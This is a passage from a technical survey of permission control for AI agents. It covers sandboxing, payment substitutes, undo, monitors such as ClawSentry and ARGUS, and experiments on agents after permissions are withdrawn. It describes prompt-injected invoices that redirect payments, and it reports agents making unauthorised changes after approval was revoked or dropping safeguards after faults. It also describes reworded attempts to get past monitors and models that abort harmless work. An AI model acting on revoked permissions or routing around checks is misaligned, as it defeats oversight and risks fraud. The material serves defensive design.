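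However, the fixed order doesn't suit the suspicious invoice, because that fraud starts with a change to the supplier's bank details and SafeHarness disables `update_ledger` last. Until level 4, the only protection against the change is SafeHarness's separate checks on each call. At level 2, the agent loses `fetch_web` but can still contact outside servers through `run_shell`. And because SafeHarness disables tools without replacing them, an agent that lost `update_ledger` would also be unable to see the pending corrections unless the company had already built `view_record`.

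SafeHarness restores one level after a run of safe actions, for example five. A hijacked agent at level 4 could therefore regain `update_ledger` by making five harmless lookups. If the hostile invoice is still in the model's input, the tool has been restored too early, which is the case that failed in Dongol's models of the fence.

Two other parts of SafeHarness would be useful in a finer-grained system. It issues a signed permit for each tool, with an expiry time and a maximum number of uses, so even a tool in a permitted tier eventually stops working. It also signs each tool's description when the company registers the tool and checks the signature before every call. If an attacker adds a hidden instruction to the description of `view_record`, the signature no longer matches and SafeHarness blocks the call.

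Lin and colleagues tested the system on 200 safety-critical tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, without an attack and under five types of attack. With DeepSeek-V3.2 in its non-thinking mode and a simple agent loop, unsafe behaviour fell from 51.2 to 28.7 per cent. A safety policy in the system prompt achieved nearly half of that improvement, reducing unsafe behaviour to 40.7 per cent. These figures cover all of SafeHarness's defences together, including filters on incoming text, so they don't show how much the tiers contributed.

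In that set-up, the share of tasks that received a meaningful response fell only from 95.3 to 94.3 per cent, but it fell from 86.5 to 77.9 per cent when a second agent reviewed the first one's actions. This measure is weak evidence of whether a downgraded agent can complete legitimate tasks, because a refusal can count as a meaningful response, and refusing is the correct answer to 63 per cent of the tasks in the full benchmark. The tools were simulated. GPT-4o-mini reviewed calls during the runs and also graded the results, so any blind spot in that model could have affected both the defence and its score.

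## Tools that cannot be split into reading and writing

The company could build `view_record` because `update_ledger` did two jobs, showing a record and saving a change, and the first works without the second. An indivisible tool can't be split this way because its interface offers no way to allow reading without also allowing writing. The reason and the best substitute vary by tool. `run_shell` can run any program, including one that writes. `pay_bill` only moves money, so it has no reading function to keep. In a web browser, a click can open an invoice or buy a printer. Some outside services issue a single key that allows every operation, even when the operations themselves are distinct.

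### Why no checker can sort every program

No checker can correctly decide for every program whether it will write, which limits any checker the company might use to pass only `run_shell` commands that won't. According to Rice's theorem, published in 1953, no algorithm can tell for every program whether its behaviour has a certain property, if some programs' behaviour has that property and others' doesn't.

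The argument for writes is short. Imagine a checker that always answers correctly whether a program will write to the ledger. Take any program P and build a new program Q around it:

```
Q:  1. run P in a simulator that discards everything P tries to write
    2. write one line to the ledger
```

Q writes to the ledger if P finishes, but never reaches step 2 if P runs forever. The checker's result for Q would therefore also show whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so the checker can't exist.

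Although this rules out a perfect checker, a useful one is still possible. It can stay safe by passing only the commands it fully recognises, though it will then refuse many harmless ones. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a study of how far people can reverse what agents do, recommends rules of this type, which identify a narrow safe form of a call instead of looking for dangerous words. But lists of supposedly read-only commands have failed in practice, so the company shouldn't rely on one alone.

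### Confining the process

A program can change a file only through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which can block the change. Because the kernel handles each write when the program attempts it, confinement can prevent writes even though no checker can predict them all.

Coding agents already work this way. Anthropic builds Claude Code's sandbox on bubblewrap, a Linux program that limits what a process can reach, and on Seatbelt, which does the same on macOS. The limits also apply to any script or program that a command starts. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) reports that OpenAI's Codex also used Seatbelt on macOS, and that on Linux it used one kernel feature to restrict file access and another to block network access.

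After a downgrade, the harness could give every `run_shell` command this view of the machine:

| Part of the machine | What the command can do with it |
|---|---|
| System programs | Read and run them |
| This month's invoices | Read them |
| Credentials and the agent's settings | Nothing, because they are absent |
| A disposable layer | Write to it until the command ends |
| Network | Nothing |

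The accounts agent mostly uses `run_shell` to convert files. For example, it might run a program that reads forty scanned invoices, creates some temporary files and prints the extracted text. If every folder were read-only, the program would probably crash when it tried to create the first temporary file. The disposable layer prevents this by storing the program's writes separately. When the command ends, the harness returns the printed text and deletes the layer.

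The company can also place the layer over the invoices folder, so that programs that must edit files in place still run. If a hostile invoice then makes the agent delete the folder, the deletion affects only the layer, and all forty invoices are still there for the next command. But the deletion will appear to have succeeded, as will any legitimate edit, and a read-only variant must never give such false confirmation. The harness therefore has to add a list of the discarded changes to the command's output. With a plain read-only folder, the program instead gets an error that correctly reports the failure, which is better if the program can handle the error.

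*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that produces such a list. Cordon copies the working files to a temporary folder, lets the command write only there, and blocks network access unless the tool has declared that it needs it. It then lists the files the command created, changed or deleted, and holds those changes until a validation step accepts or rejects them. In one test, an agent investigating a checkout fault ran a routine-looking helper command that also added data to the machine's remote-login configuration. Nothing in the command's text indicated this, but the write appeared among the held changes and Cordon blocked it.

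An unprotected agent carried out the harmful action in all 45 risky workflows. Imitations of existing defences stopped 14 in advance, and Cordon stopped all 45. Chen and colleagues built the workflows around the kinds of violation that Cordon looks for, which makes its perfect score less surprising. Copying also makes commands slower to start as the folder grows. A downgraded `run_shell` needs only the simpler half of the design, because the harness would discard every change.

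Confinement leaves several gaps for the company to close:

- A command can print any secret it can read into the model's input.
- With network access, a command can leak data directly. Anthropic warns of this for every form of isolation that lets traffic out.
- A process without network access may still reach a database or another service on the same machine, so the harness has to block those connections too.
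- The sandbox may cover only the shell. In Claude Code's case, the built-in file tools and any Model Context Protocol servers run outside it.

The sandbox may also fail to start. Anthropic says that, by default, Claude Code then shows a warning and runs the commands unconfined, although an administrator can make this a hard failure. The default suits a developer who wants to keep working, but it would cancel a downgrade.

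Codex already lets users restrict its shell manually. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a built-in profile that keeps local commands read-only, and users can switch modes during a session. A harness that made this switch automatically when the agent opened an invoice would have a read-only variant of `run_shell`.

### What can stand in for a payment

Confinement doesn't help with `pay_bill`, because a payment has to take effect outside the sandbox. The company has to decide which part of the payment process to keep.

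| Substitute | What the agent can still do | What the company gives up | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | Fill in the payee, amount and reference | A person has to send every payment | The person sends a fraudulent draft |
| Dry run | Find out whether a payment would go through | The payment itself | The answer reveals something about the account |
| Approval of the exact payment | Pay once a manager agrees | The manager's time | The manager approves a fraud |
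| Limits on amount or recipient | Pay most bills unaided | Large bills and new suppliers | Many small payments add up |
| Delay | Pay unaided, but later | Speed | Nobody looks before the time runs out |

The closest thing to a read-only `pay_bill` is a tool that drafts a payment for a person to review and send. The agent still prepares the payment but can no longer send money, so a hijacked agent can't use an old approval to make a different payment. The company should keep the drafts in its own list, since a bank might automatically send a saved payment on its due date. Drafts work well for invoices, which usually allow some weeks for payment, but poorly for trading, because the price may move before someone reviews the draft.

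A dry run submits the payment for checking only, so the bank might reply that the account number is valid and the balance sufficient. This catches mistakes early, but the balance may change before the real payment. Dry runs can also leak private information. Dongol discusses a reported attack on Secret Network, whose programs run inside protected hardware to keep their data private. The operator of a machine simulated a confidential transfer without completing it, and learned from the result whether the sender's balance covered the secret amount. With `pay_bill`, somebody who could choose the amounts and see the answers could halve the possible range of the balance with each dry run. Twenty dry runs would locate any balance below 2²⁰ pounds (about £1.05 million) to the nearest pound. The harness should limit the number of dry runs and keep the answers out of replies to suppliers.

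Requiring the manager's approval lets the agent keep paying invoices, but the manager has to notice what is wrong. In the suspicious invoice, the supplier's name and the amount are correct, and only the account number has changed. A request such as "Pay £4,200 to the printing firm?" leaves out the account number, which is the detail the manager needs. The approval screen should show the requested account next to the one in the ledger and flag the difference. It should also appear rarely, because Anthropic's paid testers refused few dangerous commands after answering many requests.

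A limit on each payment doesn't limit the total. An agent that may pay up to £5,000 at a time can send £500,000 in a hundred payments. Surapani and colleagues name the lack of limits on accumulated actions as one of the two main gaps in how systems now authorise agents. A monthly limit of £20,000, like the one in the usage control example, would close this gap for a single agent. But ten sub-agents that each keep their own count can send £200,000 a month between them, so they must all share one count.

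For the half-hedged trading agent, allowing only orders that reduce an open position works better than removing write access. The agent couldn't place the hedge it had planned in another instrument, but it could sell what it had just bought, which would also end the exposure, perhaps at a loss. It would keep some write access, but if it had been hijacked, it couldn't take on new positions.

### Holding a payment before release

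Delaying a `pay_bill` call preserves more of the tool's function than the other options do, provided something useful happens during the wait. In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) test a system that holds an irreversible call, tells the agent that the call is queued, and releases it only once the related steps have succeeded and no earlier conflicting work can still arrive. Their tests used messages to a real receiver and included 500 trials in which something, such as a failed step or a veto, should have stopped the message.

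| Method | Invalid messages that got out, of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Send at once and compensate afterwards | 400 |
| Restore the agent's saved state and retry | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the tool wrongly labelled as reversible | 300 |

Every method also delivered all 500 valid messages. Two older designs matched Atomix's zero failures, but they needed 30 and 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. The last row matters most for a company that writes its own labels, because a single wrong label brought back most of the failures.

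Atomix checks whether the surrounding steps worked, but not whether anyone wanted the payment. Its gate would therefore release payment for a fraudulent invoice if those steps succeeded. The company can add its own check before release, such as comparing the account with the payee list or waiting for a manager's approval.

Any substitute that ends in a real payment must also handle a lost confirmation. If the bank moved the money before the connection dropped, an agent that tries again will pay twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) injected this fault into twelve business tasks, using two small open models. On the wire-transfer task, agents that simply retried recovered in 65 per cent of trials and duplicated the transfer in the other 35. Adding an idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving service recognise a repeated request, raised recovery to 100 per cent.

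But a key works only if the service checks it, and just three of the twelve services did. Across all the tasks, keys raised recovery from 42.8 to 53.5 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The company should find out whether its bank supports keys. If it does, the harness could make the key from the supplier and invoice number, so that a retry with a slightly different reference still counts as the same payment.

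A mixture seems best for the accounts agent. After it opens a suspicious invoice, it should only draft payments. For ordinary invoices, it can submit payments to listed suppliers, up to a shared monthly total, and the harness can hold them until the end of the day.

### Browsers

A browser is harder to restrict because its operations are general. An agent clicks, types and opens addresses both to look up a delivery date and to order paper.

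Google's design for Chrome's agent divides permissions by website. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a gating function that sorts the sites relevant to each task into two sets. The agent can read from read-only sites, and it can also click and type on read-writable ones. Chrome doesn't show the agent content from any other site, even an advertisement embedded in a page the agent may read. The gating function never receives the text of web pages, so a hostile page can't directly cause it to add a site. However, when Google announced the design in December 2025, the first version in Chrome tracked only the read-writable set.

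Moving a supplier's portal from the read-writable set to the read-only one would be a natural downgrade. The agent could still read the page it was on but could no longer press "Confirm new bank details". It would also lose harmless clicks, such as opening a menu or running a search, and many portals show very little without them.

An agent with read-only access to a site still sends requests to its server, and opening the wrong link, such as a one-time confirmation link, can change something there. Chrome reduces this risk by checking any address the model generates and allowing only known, public ones. This keeps the agent from hiding private data in an address, and it probably also blocks most confirmation links.

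On a read-writable site, permission to click covers both downloading an invoice and placing an order. Chrome therefore asks the user before the agent visits a site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and before it signs in with a saved password. Recognising a purchase is less certain, and Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause" before payments, messages and similar steps.

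Closing a browser tab can destroy unsaved text, so a fixed read or write label on "close tab" will sometimes be wrong. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into web forms, closed the tab and then restored it. Text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor disappeared in all three. The browsers ran under different test conditions, so the results don't show that Safari is worse in general.

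Waghmare and Sufi also tested a rule that treats fetching a web page as a possible disclosure once the agent has read any data. They replayed old benchmark runs, including 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action. An agent that had to ask the user only before writes would have asked before 18 of those actions. With the extra rule, it would have asked before all 29. Over 1,209 harmless runs, the extra rule raised the number of requests only from 1,895 to 1,904. However, users would be interrupted about one and a half times per run with or without the extra rule, and the replay can't show how they would have answered.

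The accounts agent rarely needs to click on anything. After a downgrade, the harness could give it a separate browser that isn't signed in to any site and returns only the text of a page. Opening a page while signed out is unlikely to change the company's account. The agent would be unable to read any page behind a login, and the company would still have to restrict which addresses the agent can open.

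### Services with one broad permission

Sometimes the read and write operations are separate but share one credential. The company's courier might issue a single key for both tracking parcels and booking collections. A gateway can hold this key and forward only tracking requests, so the agent gets a read-only variant. The company must keep the key out of any file that `run_shell` can read, because the courier would accept a booking from anyone who has the key, just as Railway accepted a deletion from the PocketOS agent.

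The gateway should list the operations it allows. If the courier's interface accepts every request as a free-form command, the gateway has the same problem as the checker for shell commands. In that case, ordinary software could download the tracking records every hour, and the agent could read that copy without contacting the courier.

A tool that both reads and deletes can also carry contradictory labels. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex always asks for approval if such a tool has a destructive label, even if it also has a read-only one. This rule is sensible, but it doesn't help if the developer left off the destructive label.

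### Undoing a write

If the company could reliably undo whatever the agent did, it wouldn't have to withdraw so many tools. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Somebody must have recorded that state in full, the agent or its user must have the right to write it back, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. They sort actions into five classes by how far each falls short of these conditions.

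| Class | What recovery takes | Example for the accounts agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because nothing changed | Looking up a payment |
| R1 | Restoring the earlier state exactly | Editing a private working file after saving a copy |
| R2 | A further action, at a known and limited cost | Cancelling an order for a fixed fee |
| R3 | Another person's help or open-ended effort | Paying a known supplier twice |
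| R4 | Nothing can recover it | Emailing a supplier's bank details to a stranger |

A call's class depends on its arguments as well as the tool. A duplicate payment to the printing firm is R3, but a payment to a fraudster who has emptied the account is R4. By default, the software that Waghmare and Sufi test requires approval for calls classed R2 or higher.

They also classified 536 tools from 20 servers. Of the 203 that change anything, they put 115 in R4. The labels are drafts written with AI help. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of them, also with AI help, he kept 75 and raised 67 to a more serious class. A company borrowing such a list therefore has reason to doubt the entries that rate a tool as less serious.

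**Transactions** give the cleanest undo, but it is available for the shortest time. Until the ledger service commits a transaction, it can cancel every change in it. Afterwards, only another write can reverse the changes, and that write should take effect only if the value is still what the agent left there. In Waghmare and Sufi's database tests, a conditional correction of this kind restored the old value if nobody had changed the row since, and otherwise did nothing.

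Snapshots reach further back but can destroy other people's work. If the agent edits a supplier file at 10:00, a colleague adds a note at 11:00 and the company restores the 09:00 copy at noon, the note is lost. In the file tests, restoring the whole file erased a later edit every time. A merge that removed only the agent's change kept the colleague's text when the edits were in different paragraphs. When they were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. Git, the version-control system, had a similar problem. If a colleague had committed after the agent did, the documented command for undoing the latest commit removed the colleague's commit and left the agent's in place.

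Restoring the agent itself from a snapshot is riskier still. If the harness returns the agent to its state before a payment, the agent has no record of the payment and may pay again. In the Atomix tests, 200 of the 500 invalid messages got out this way when the agent's saved state was the only protection.

**Compensating actions** make up for an effect instead of erasing it, as a refund does for a payment. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a method that logs each completed action. After a failure, the method retries and looks for an alternative before it starts to compensate. It then reverses dependent actions before those they rely on. If the accounts agent had created a supplier and then entered an invoice for it, the method would remove the invoice first. Each action needs its own compensating action, but some actions have none. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for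 Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions in advance into compensable, partly compensable and non-compensable, and requires explicit authorisation for the last group.

### What nobody can take back

Sending a message changes what the recipient has and knows, which the company doesn't control. Deleting the email from the server removes only one copy. The recipient may have read, forwarded or saved it, and the company can't inspect every place it might have gone. A mail system's recall button works only if the recipient's side cooperates, and an attacker won't cooperate.

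A disclosed password is a partial exception, because the company can change the password and make the attacker's copy useless. Nothing similar works for a supplier's payment history or an employee's salary, because the harm comes from somebody knowing it. The only protection for this kind of information is to prevent the disclosure.

### How often recovery works

Measured results vary enormously, mostly because they measure different things.

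| Evidence | What it measured | Full recovery | Cost or limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | Rolling back five scripted agent failures | 15 of 15 checks | 4.17 milliseconds for a typical rollback; local files only |
| Atomix | Retail tasks with a 30% chance of a fault at each call | 17 of 30 tasks | 17 lines of code per tool |
| UndoBench | Tasks with a lost confirmation, using idempotency keys | 53.5% of otherwise successful trials | Works reliably only where the service checks keys |

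Restoring local files is fast and dependable because the system controls everything involved. Completing a whole task after faults is much harder. In the Atomix test, restoring the agent's saved state did almost as well as Atomix, completing 16 of 30 tasks (53 per cent), while the other methods completed at most 7 per cent.

Recovery features do worse in reports from ordinary use. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) collects 128 public reports of people relying on a recovery feature in 38 agent products and frameworks. Of these, 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial recovery and 45 a failure, while 10 had unclear outcomes. Undoing the agent's changes worked fully in one of 15 cases. One user of the coding agent Aider undid a bad edit and lost their own unsaved changes with it. In Kilo Code, another coding agent, the revert feature undid the main agent's edits but not those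 of its sub-agents.

These figures aren't failure rates, because for 98 of the reports the only evidence was a complaint or query on GitHub, and people seldom write one when undo has worked. Language models also did the initial coding, though Hapuarachchi checked every result. The evidence is stronger that none of the 38 products could compensate for effects in outside systems. Several research prototypes can, including Robust Agent Compensation, which Hapuarachchi helped to write. Logs did best of the features, with 7 full recoveries in 25 reports and no outright failures, because they let people work out what had happened and repair it by hand.

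Even less is known about agents that run for months with a stored memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, found 27 works relevant to recovery. None reported how often recovery succeeds after stored data is corrupted, how much is lost or what resources it takes.

On this evidence, the company can rely on undo for its own files and for ledger entries that nobody else has changed, but not for payments or messages. The table shows how this applies after a downgrade to each kind of tool that cannot be split.

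| Tool | Why it can't be split | Best substitute | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| `run_shell` or a code interpreter | Any program may write, and no checker can always tell | A confined process with read-only files, no network and a disposable layer | Commands can print secrets; the sandbox may fail to start |
| `pay_bill` | Paying is its whole purpose | Drafts after suspicious content; otherwise held payments to listed suppliers, under a shared total | A person sends a fraudulent draft; a listed supplier overcharges |
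| Sending email | Sending is its whole purpose | Drafts, with the recipient and full text on view | Nobody can recall a message once a person has sent it |
| Placing trades | Trading is its whole purpose, and waiting changes the price | Orders that can only reduce an open position | The agent sells at a bad price |
| A web browser | The same click may read or buy | A browser with no logins that returns only text, for approved addresses | Opening a page can still change something or send data |
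| An outside service with one key | The key allows everything | A gateway that holds the key and passes on listed reads, or a regular copy of the data | Anyone who finds the key can write; the copy may be out of date |

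## How agents behave after a permission is withdrawn, and how it is restored

After the harness withdraws `update_ledger` or replaces `pay_bill` with a drafting tool, the agent still has a task to finish and may stop, ask for help or look for another way to do the same thing. Santos-Grueiro, whose CommitGate checks approvals at each write, also tested what models do when an approval disappears during a task.

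### Whether agents notice the change

In the main test, an agent worked through 18 tasks in which it had to read a record, prepare a change and save it. The system prompt allowed a change only while its approval and the conditions behind that approval still held. After the agent's first attempt to prepare or save the change, the owner withdrew the approval or altered something the approval depended on. In some runs the agent received no notice, in some it received a factual notice in the result of the preparation step, and in others it had a status tool it could call.

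The table shows how often each model completed the task through an unauthorised change when nothing blocked the write.

| Model | No notice | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

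Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's API refused some of the requests as possible cyber misuse.

The first column overstates the models' avoidable errors. In 22 of the 36 cases without notice, the agent could not have used its tools to discover that its authority had changed, so any agent that finished the task did so without authority. In the other 14, the agent could have discovered this by rereading the record, but GPT still made the unauthorised change in 8 and Gemma in 13.

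A status tool helped only GPT, which checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs. Sonnet did so in only 12. The harness should therefore send a notice of the change instead of waiting for the agent to check. A notice can still come too late. In 12 of Qwen's 15 unauthorised completions, the model had requested the write in the same step as the preparation.

Obeying a notice can also be hard to tell apart from general caution. In a simpler test, models had to choose between committing and aborting a change after seeing whether a record was still valid. Qwen committed 207 of the 215 changes that the test had flagged as invalid, while GPT committed 4 and Sonnet none. But GPT also aborted all 54 harmless changes and requested a further check that the test didn't allow. Sonnet aborted 32 of the 54. An accounts agent that reacted this way to losing `pay_bill` might stop work it was still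 allowed to do.

Task success doesn't show whether an agent acted after its permission was withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro adapted three customer service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench and withdrew the customer's approval just before the agent's first change. Without protection, GPT, Sonnet, Fable and Gemma made the change in all 12 of their runs. The benchmark gave every run full marks because it checks only the final state of the database.

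### A permitted way round

In another experiment, coding agents fixed old bugs in Requests, a Python library, and published the result. They had separate approvals for production, which users rely on, and staging, where releases are tested first. After an agent had read its production approval, the owner withdrew it without telling the agent.

GPT, Fable and Sonnet made 12 such attempts through a publication service that checked only whether the code and its destination were unchanged, and all 12 reached production. A protected service that also checked the approval let none through, but it published all 12 releases in runs where the approval was still in force. In the 12 protected runs where approval was silently withdrawn, the agents published to staging in 11 and stopped in the other.

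A company would want an agent to respond this way, but the release instructions had told the agents to use staging if they lost production approval. The result shows that they could follow a prepared alternative, but it doesn't show that they would have found a safe one themselves. None of them checked the approval's status before first trying to publish. Qwen and Gemma published in only 2 of their 32 runs, mostly because they ran into errors or request limits, so their results provide little evidence about how agents respond when approval is withdrawn.

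Agents were less consistent at finding a permitted way to continue. Each model had 42 protected runs in the main test where it could have continued legitimately, for example by rereading a record and preparing the change again. GPT did this in 30 runs, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9. Fable did it in all 29 runs that its provider didn't refuse. A refusal message that named the permitted next step would probably have helped Sonnet most, because Sonnet completed all its tasks when nothing changed.

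### When a safety check fails

An agent may also drop a safeguard because the service that provides it fails. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, gave agents tasks that required a precaution, such as backing up a file before editing it, scanning a document before uploading it, or validating access before querying a database. They then made some services fail, without adding any hostile instructions.

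When the fault targeted the protective service, the agent lost a required protection afterwards in 41 of 249 runs, compared with 9 of 247 when the fault was random. Part of this gap is due to agents encountering the two types of fault at different rates. The agent still completed the task in 39 of the 50 runs where it lost a protection, so a user who looked only at the result would have seen nothing wrong.

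Even in runs without a fault, agents skipped the precaution in 84 of 251. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a protection in response to a fault, but in 25 of its 36 targeted runs it had worked without one from the start. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its targeted runs. Several of the seven models, including GPT-4o mini, are much older than the ones Santos-Grueiro tested, so the rates may not apply to current agents.

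Ma and colleagues then varied what the agent was told about the failure, which made little difference. Losses occurred in 43 of 143 runs when it was described as failed, 44 of 143 when it was described as incomplete and 48 of 142 when it was described as unknown. Some agents also had a tool that checked signed evidence of whether the protection was in place. In 68 runs, agents received a genuine negative result from this tool but went on planning unprotected operations.

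Nobody revoked a permission in these experiments, and an agent should respond differently to a revoked permission than to a broken tool. If a document scanner is down, the agent is still allowed to upload scanned documents, so looking for another scanner is sensible. But if the company has revoked the agent's permission to change the ledger, the company also wants to prevent the agent from changing it some other way.

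| What happened | What the agent may do | What the harness should report |
|---|---|---|
| The ledger service is down | Try again later | The service is unavailable; permission is unchanged |
| The service that matches invoices to orders is down | Use another approved check, or wait | The payment still needs a check |
| The company has revoked changes to the ledger | Read the ledger and report unfinished work | Permission withdrawn, by any route; whom to ask |

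If the harness reported a revocation as a timeout, even a well-behaved agent would try again or look for a substitute. An accurate message avoids that confusion, but the 68 runs show that it can't replace enforcement.

### Attaching the safeguard to the effect

ARGUS, the remedy proposed by Ma and colleagues, attaches each requirement to the effect, not to a particular sequence of tools. For an upload, the current version of the file must have passed a scan, and the agent must have authority to send it to that destination. An alternative scanner can meet the scan requirement. If the agent edits the file afterwards, the scan no longer counts.

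ARGUS can also test an agent's new plan on copies before any real operation runs. Suppose the backup service fails, and the agent plans to edit a file and then copy it. The backup would contain the edited version instead of the original, so ARGUS rejects the plan. It would accept a plan that copies the file first and then edits it. After a plan passes the trial, ARGUS checks the requirements again before each real operation, because a file or an approval may have changed since the trial.

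In a separate set of 864 runs, agents lost a required protection 97 times without ARGUS and never in the 576 runs that used it. A working gate should prevent every such loss, so the completion figures are more informative. After a fault, DeepSeek Flash completed 28 of 36 tasks safely when ARGUS only blocked unsafe operations, and all 35 when it also explained how to meet the requirement. GPT-4o mini improved from 9 of 35 to 21 of 33, although the uncertainty range included no improvement. Qwen Plus gained less, and DeepSeek V4 Pro had little room to improve.

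Another test changed the agent's authority between planning and execution by revoking it, letting it expire or altering it in one of five other ways. One version of ARGUS relied on the authority from the start of the session and allowed all 112 operations that used outdated authority, while a second version checked the current authority before each operation and rejected them all. The second version also allowed all 16 recoveries in which the authority was still valid. Scripts chose the operations, so the test shows that the check works, but not how a model would respond to the rejections.

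### Remembering what the system refused

If the accounts agent is not allowed to change a supplier's bank details, the rule has to cover every tool that could change them. ClawSentry, a monitor from Wang and colleagues, blocks risky actions in coding agents. It translates each call into the capability it uses and the target it affects, so the same rules apply to a shell command and a dedicated tool with the same effect.

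It also remembers the effects it has refused during a session. Without that memory, a monitor might refuse a change to the printing firm's account number and then judge a reworded attempt as if it were the first. For the accounts agent, the record might work as follows:

```
14:01  update_ledger: change printing firm's account   refuse, remember
14:02  run_shell: write the same field by script       same effect, refuse
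14:03  view_record: read printing firm's record        different effect, allow
14:04  update_ledger: change courier's phone number    different target, check as usual
```

ClawSentry uses fixed rules to handle exact repeats of a refused call. When it isn't clear whether a call through another tool would have the same effect as the refused one, ClawSentry sends the call to a reviewing model that can read files but can't run commands or change anything. A separate model may flag the call as a possible continuation of an earlier refused attempt, but it doesn't decide the outcome.

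On a sample of 60 test cases with Codex as the agent, attacks succeeded in 12.7 per cent of runs with this memory (7 of 55) and 19.3 per cent without it (11 of 57), a difference that could be chance. Task completion was also higher without the memory, at 29.8 per cent compared with 25.5 per cent, which suggests the memory may block some useful work. The attacks came from an existing benchmark, and nobody had adapted them to get around ClawSentry.

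The idea seems sound, though this evidence for it is thin. The record needs to describe the refused effect precisely, because an entry with only "publishing refused" would have blocked the 11 legitimate releases to staging. The method also can't recognise the effect of every shell command, so `run_shell` still needs its sandbox.

### Finishing half-finished work

Refusing every write can leave work in a harmful state, as with MI9's trading agent, which may have bought shares but not yet placed the order that offsets the risk. Suppose it holds £1 million of shares whose price typically moves by 2 per cent over an eight-hour trading day. If a person takes half an hour to respond, and price movements grow with the square root of time, the typical movement during the wait is:

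```
£1,000,000 × 2% × √(0.5 / 8) = £5,000
```

The movement could produce a gain as easily as a loss, but the second order was meant to avoid that gamble. If the order costs £300 in fees, allowing it is reasonable, provided it is the planned order. The harness can check this against a record of the plan made before the trouble started. If nobody knows when the trouble started, selling the shares is safer, because the harness can confirm from the broker's records that the sale reduces the position.

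A limited write is justified if it meets four conditions:

- Leaving the work unfinished would cause real harm before a person could respond.
- Records outside the agent confirm what needs finishing or reversing.
- None of the details come from the suspicious content.
- The permission covers that one write and expires soon afterwards.

When outside records supply every detail, ordinary software can usually make the write, so the agent doesn't need the permission at all. The accounts company could apply the conditions like this:

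| Unfinished work | Possible write | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The bank has paid the courier, but the ledger shows the bill as unpaid | Record the payment from the bank's confirmation | Allow it; the harness can make the entry |
| The agent changed an account number after reading a hostile invoice | Restore the old number if nobody has edited it since | Allow it; the old number is in the ledger's history |
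| The agent was about to pay the new account | Send the payment | Refuse it; the account number came from the invoice |
| The agent has paid six of ten bills | Pay the other four | Refuse it; they can wait for a person |

MI9's planning intervention lets the agent finish its current task before a review. This suits an agent whose behaviour has drifted gradually, but it is a poor response to a hostile invoice, because the fraudulent payment may already be part of the current task.

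A fence makes this problem easier to handle because the harness controls when the agent reads untrusted content. If the agent has paid a bill but not recorded it, the harness can delay opening the next invoice until the entry is in the ledger. An alarm can go off between any two steps, so a company that relies on alarms needs the limited writes more often.

### Conditions for giving a tool back

Wang and colleagues describe how MI9 restricts an agent's tools but give no criteria for returning them. Shajari's ACCA can restore authority when the supporting evidence applies again. The evidence required to restore a tool should depend on why the company withdrew it.

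| Reason for the withdrawal | What has to be true first | Who can restore the tool | Fresh session? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent was about to read untrusted content | That content can no longer reach the model | The harness, automatically | Yes |
| A detector raised an alarm | Someone has reviewed the agent's actions and their cause | The reviewer | Yes, unless the cause was clearly harmless |
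| Conditions moved outside those in the agent's evaluation | They have returned to the tested range, or a new evaluation covers them | The policy service, automatically | No |
| A manager withdrew an approval | There is a new approval | The manager, or someone with the same authority | No |
| A protective service failed | The service works, and the missing check is complete | The harness, automatically | No |

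Automatic restoration, like the widening of permissions, should depend on evidence that the agent can't produce itself, such as a market data feed or the harness's record of the session. ClawSentry has a similar rule for permissions that a task legitimately needs. It accepts them only through the operator's channels, so text from an attacker can't add any.

A fresh session excludes the hostile text and any notes the agent saved after reading it, as Dongol's results require, but it also removes the agent's knowledge of what it was doing. The harness should build the handover from the ledger and the bank's records, listing which bills the agent has paid, which it has recorded and which it has not yet started. It should not ask the old session for a summary, because a hijacked agent could include the injected instruction in the summary.

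Restoring a permission shouldn't revive old approvals. Under ACCA's authority epochs, if a trading limit falls in epoch 42 and recovers in epoch 43, an order approved in epoch 41 stays invalid, even though the limit is the same again. Prices and other facts may have changed in between. If the company changed the model or its prompt during the suspension, the earlier evidence may not apply to the new version.

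The permission can be restored in stages. The accounts agent might first draft payments, then make payments that a manager approves, and then pay listed suppliers on its own.

### Avoiding rapid switching

If one threshold controls both withdrawal and restoration, a measurement that hovers around it can switch a tool on and off repeatedly. Each switch cancels queued actions and gives the model another set of permissions to follow. Engineers usually solve this by setting a lower threshold for recovery and requiring the measurement to stay below it for some time.

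Suppose a trading agent loses its permission to place live orders when a volatility index exceeds 30. Under the second rule below, it regains the permission only after the index has stayed below 25 for half an hour.

| Time | Index | One threshold at 30 | Withdraw above 30, restore after 30 minutes below 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 28 | Allowed | Allowed |
| 14:10 | 31 | Withdrawn | Withdrawn |
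| 14:20 | 29 | Allowed | Withdrawn |
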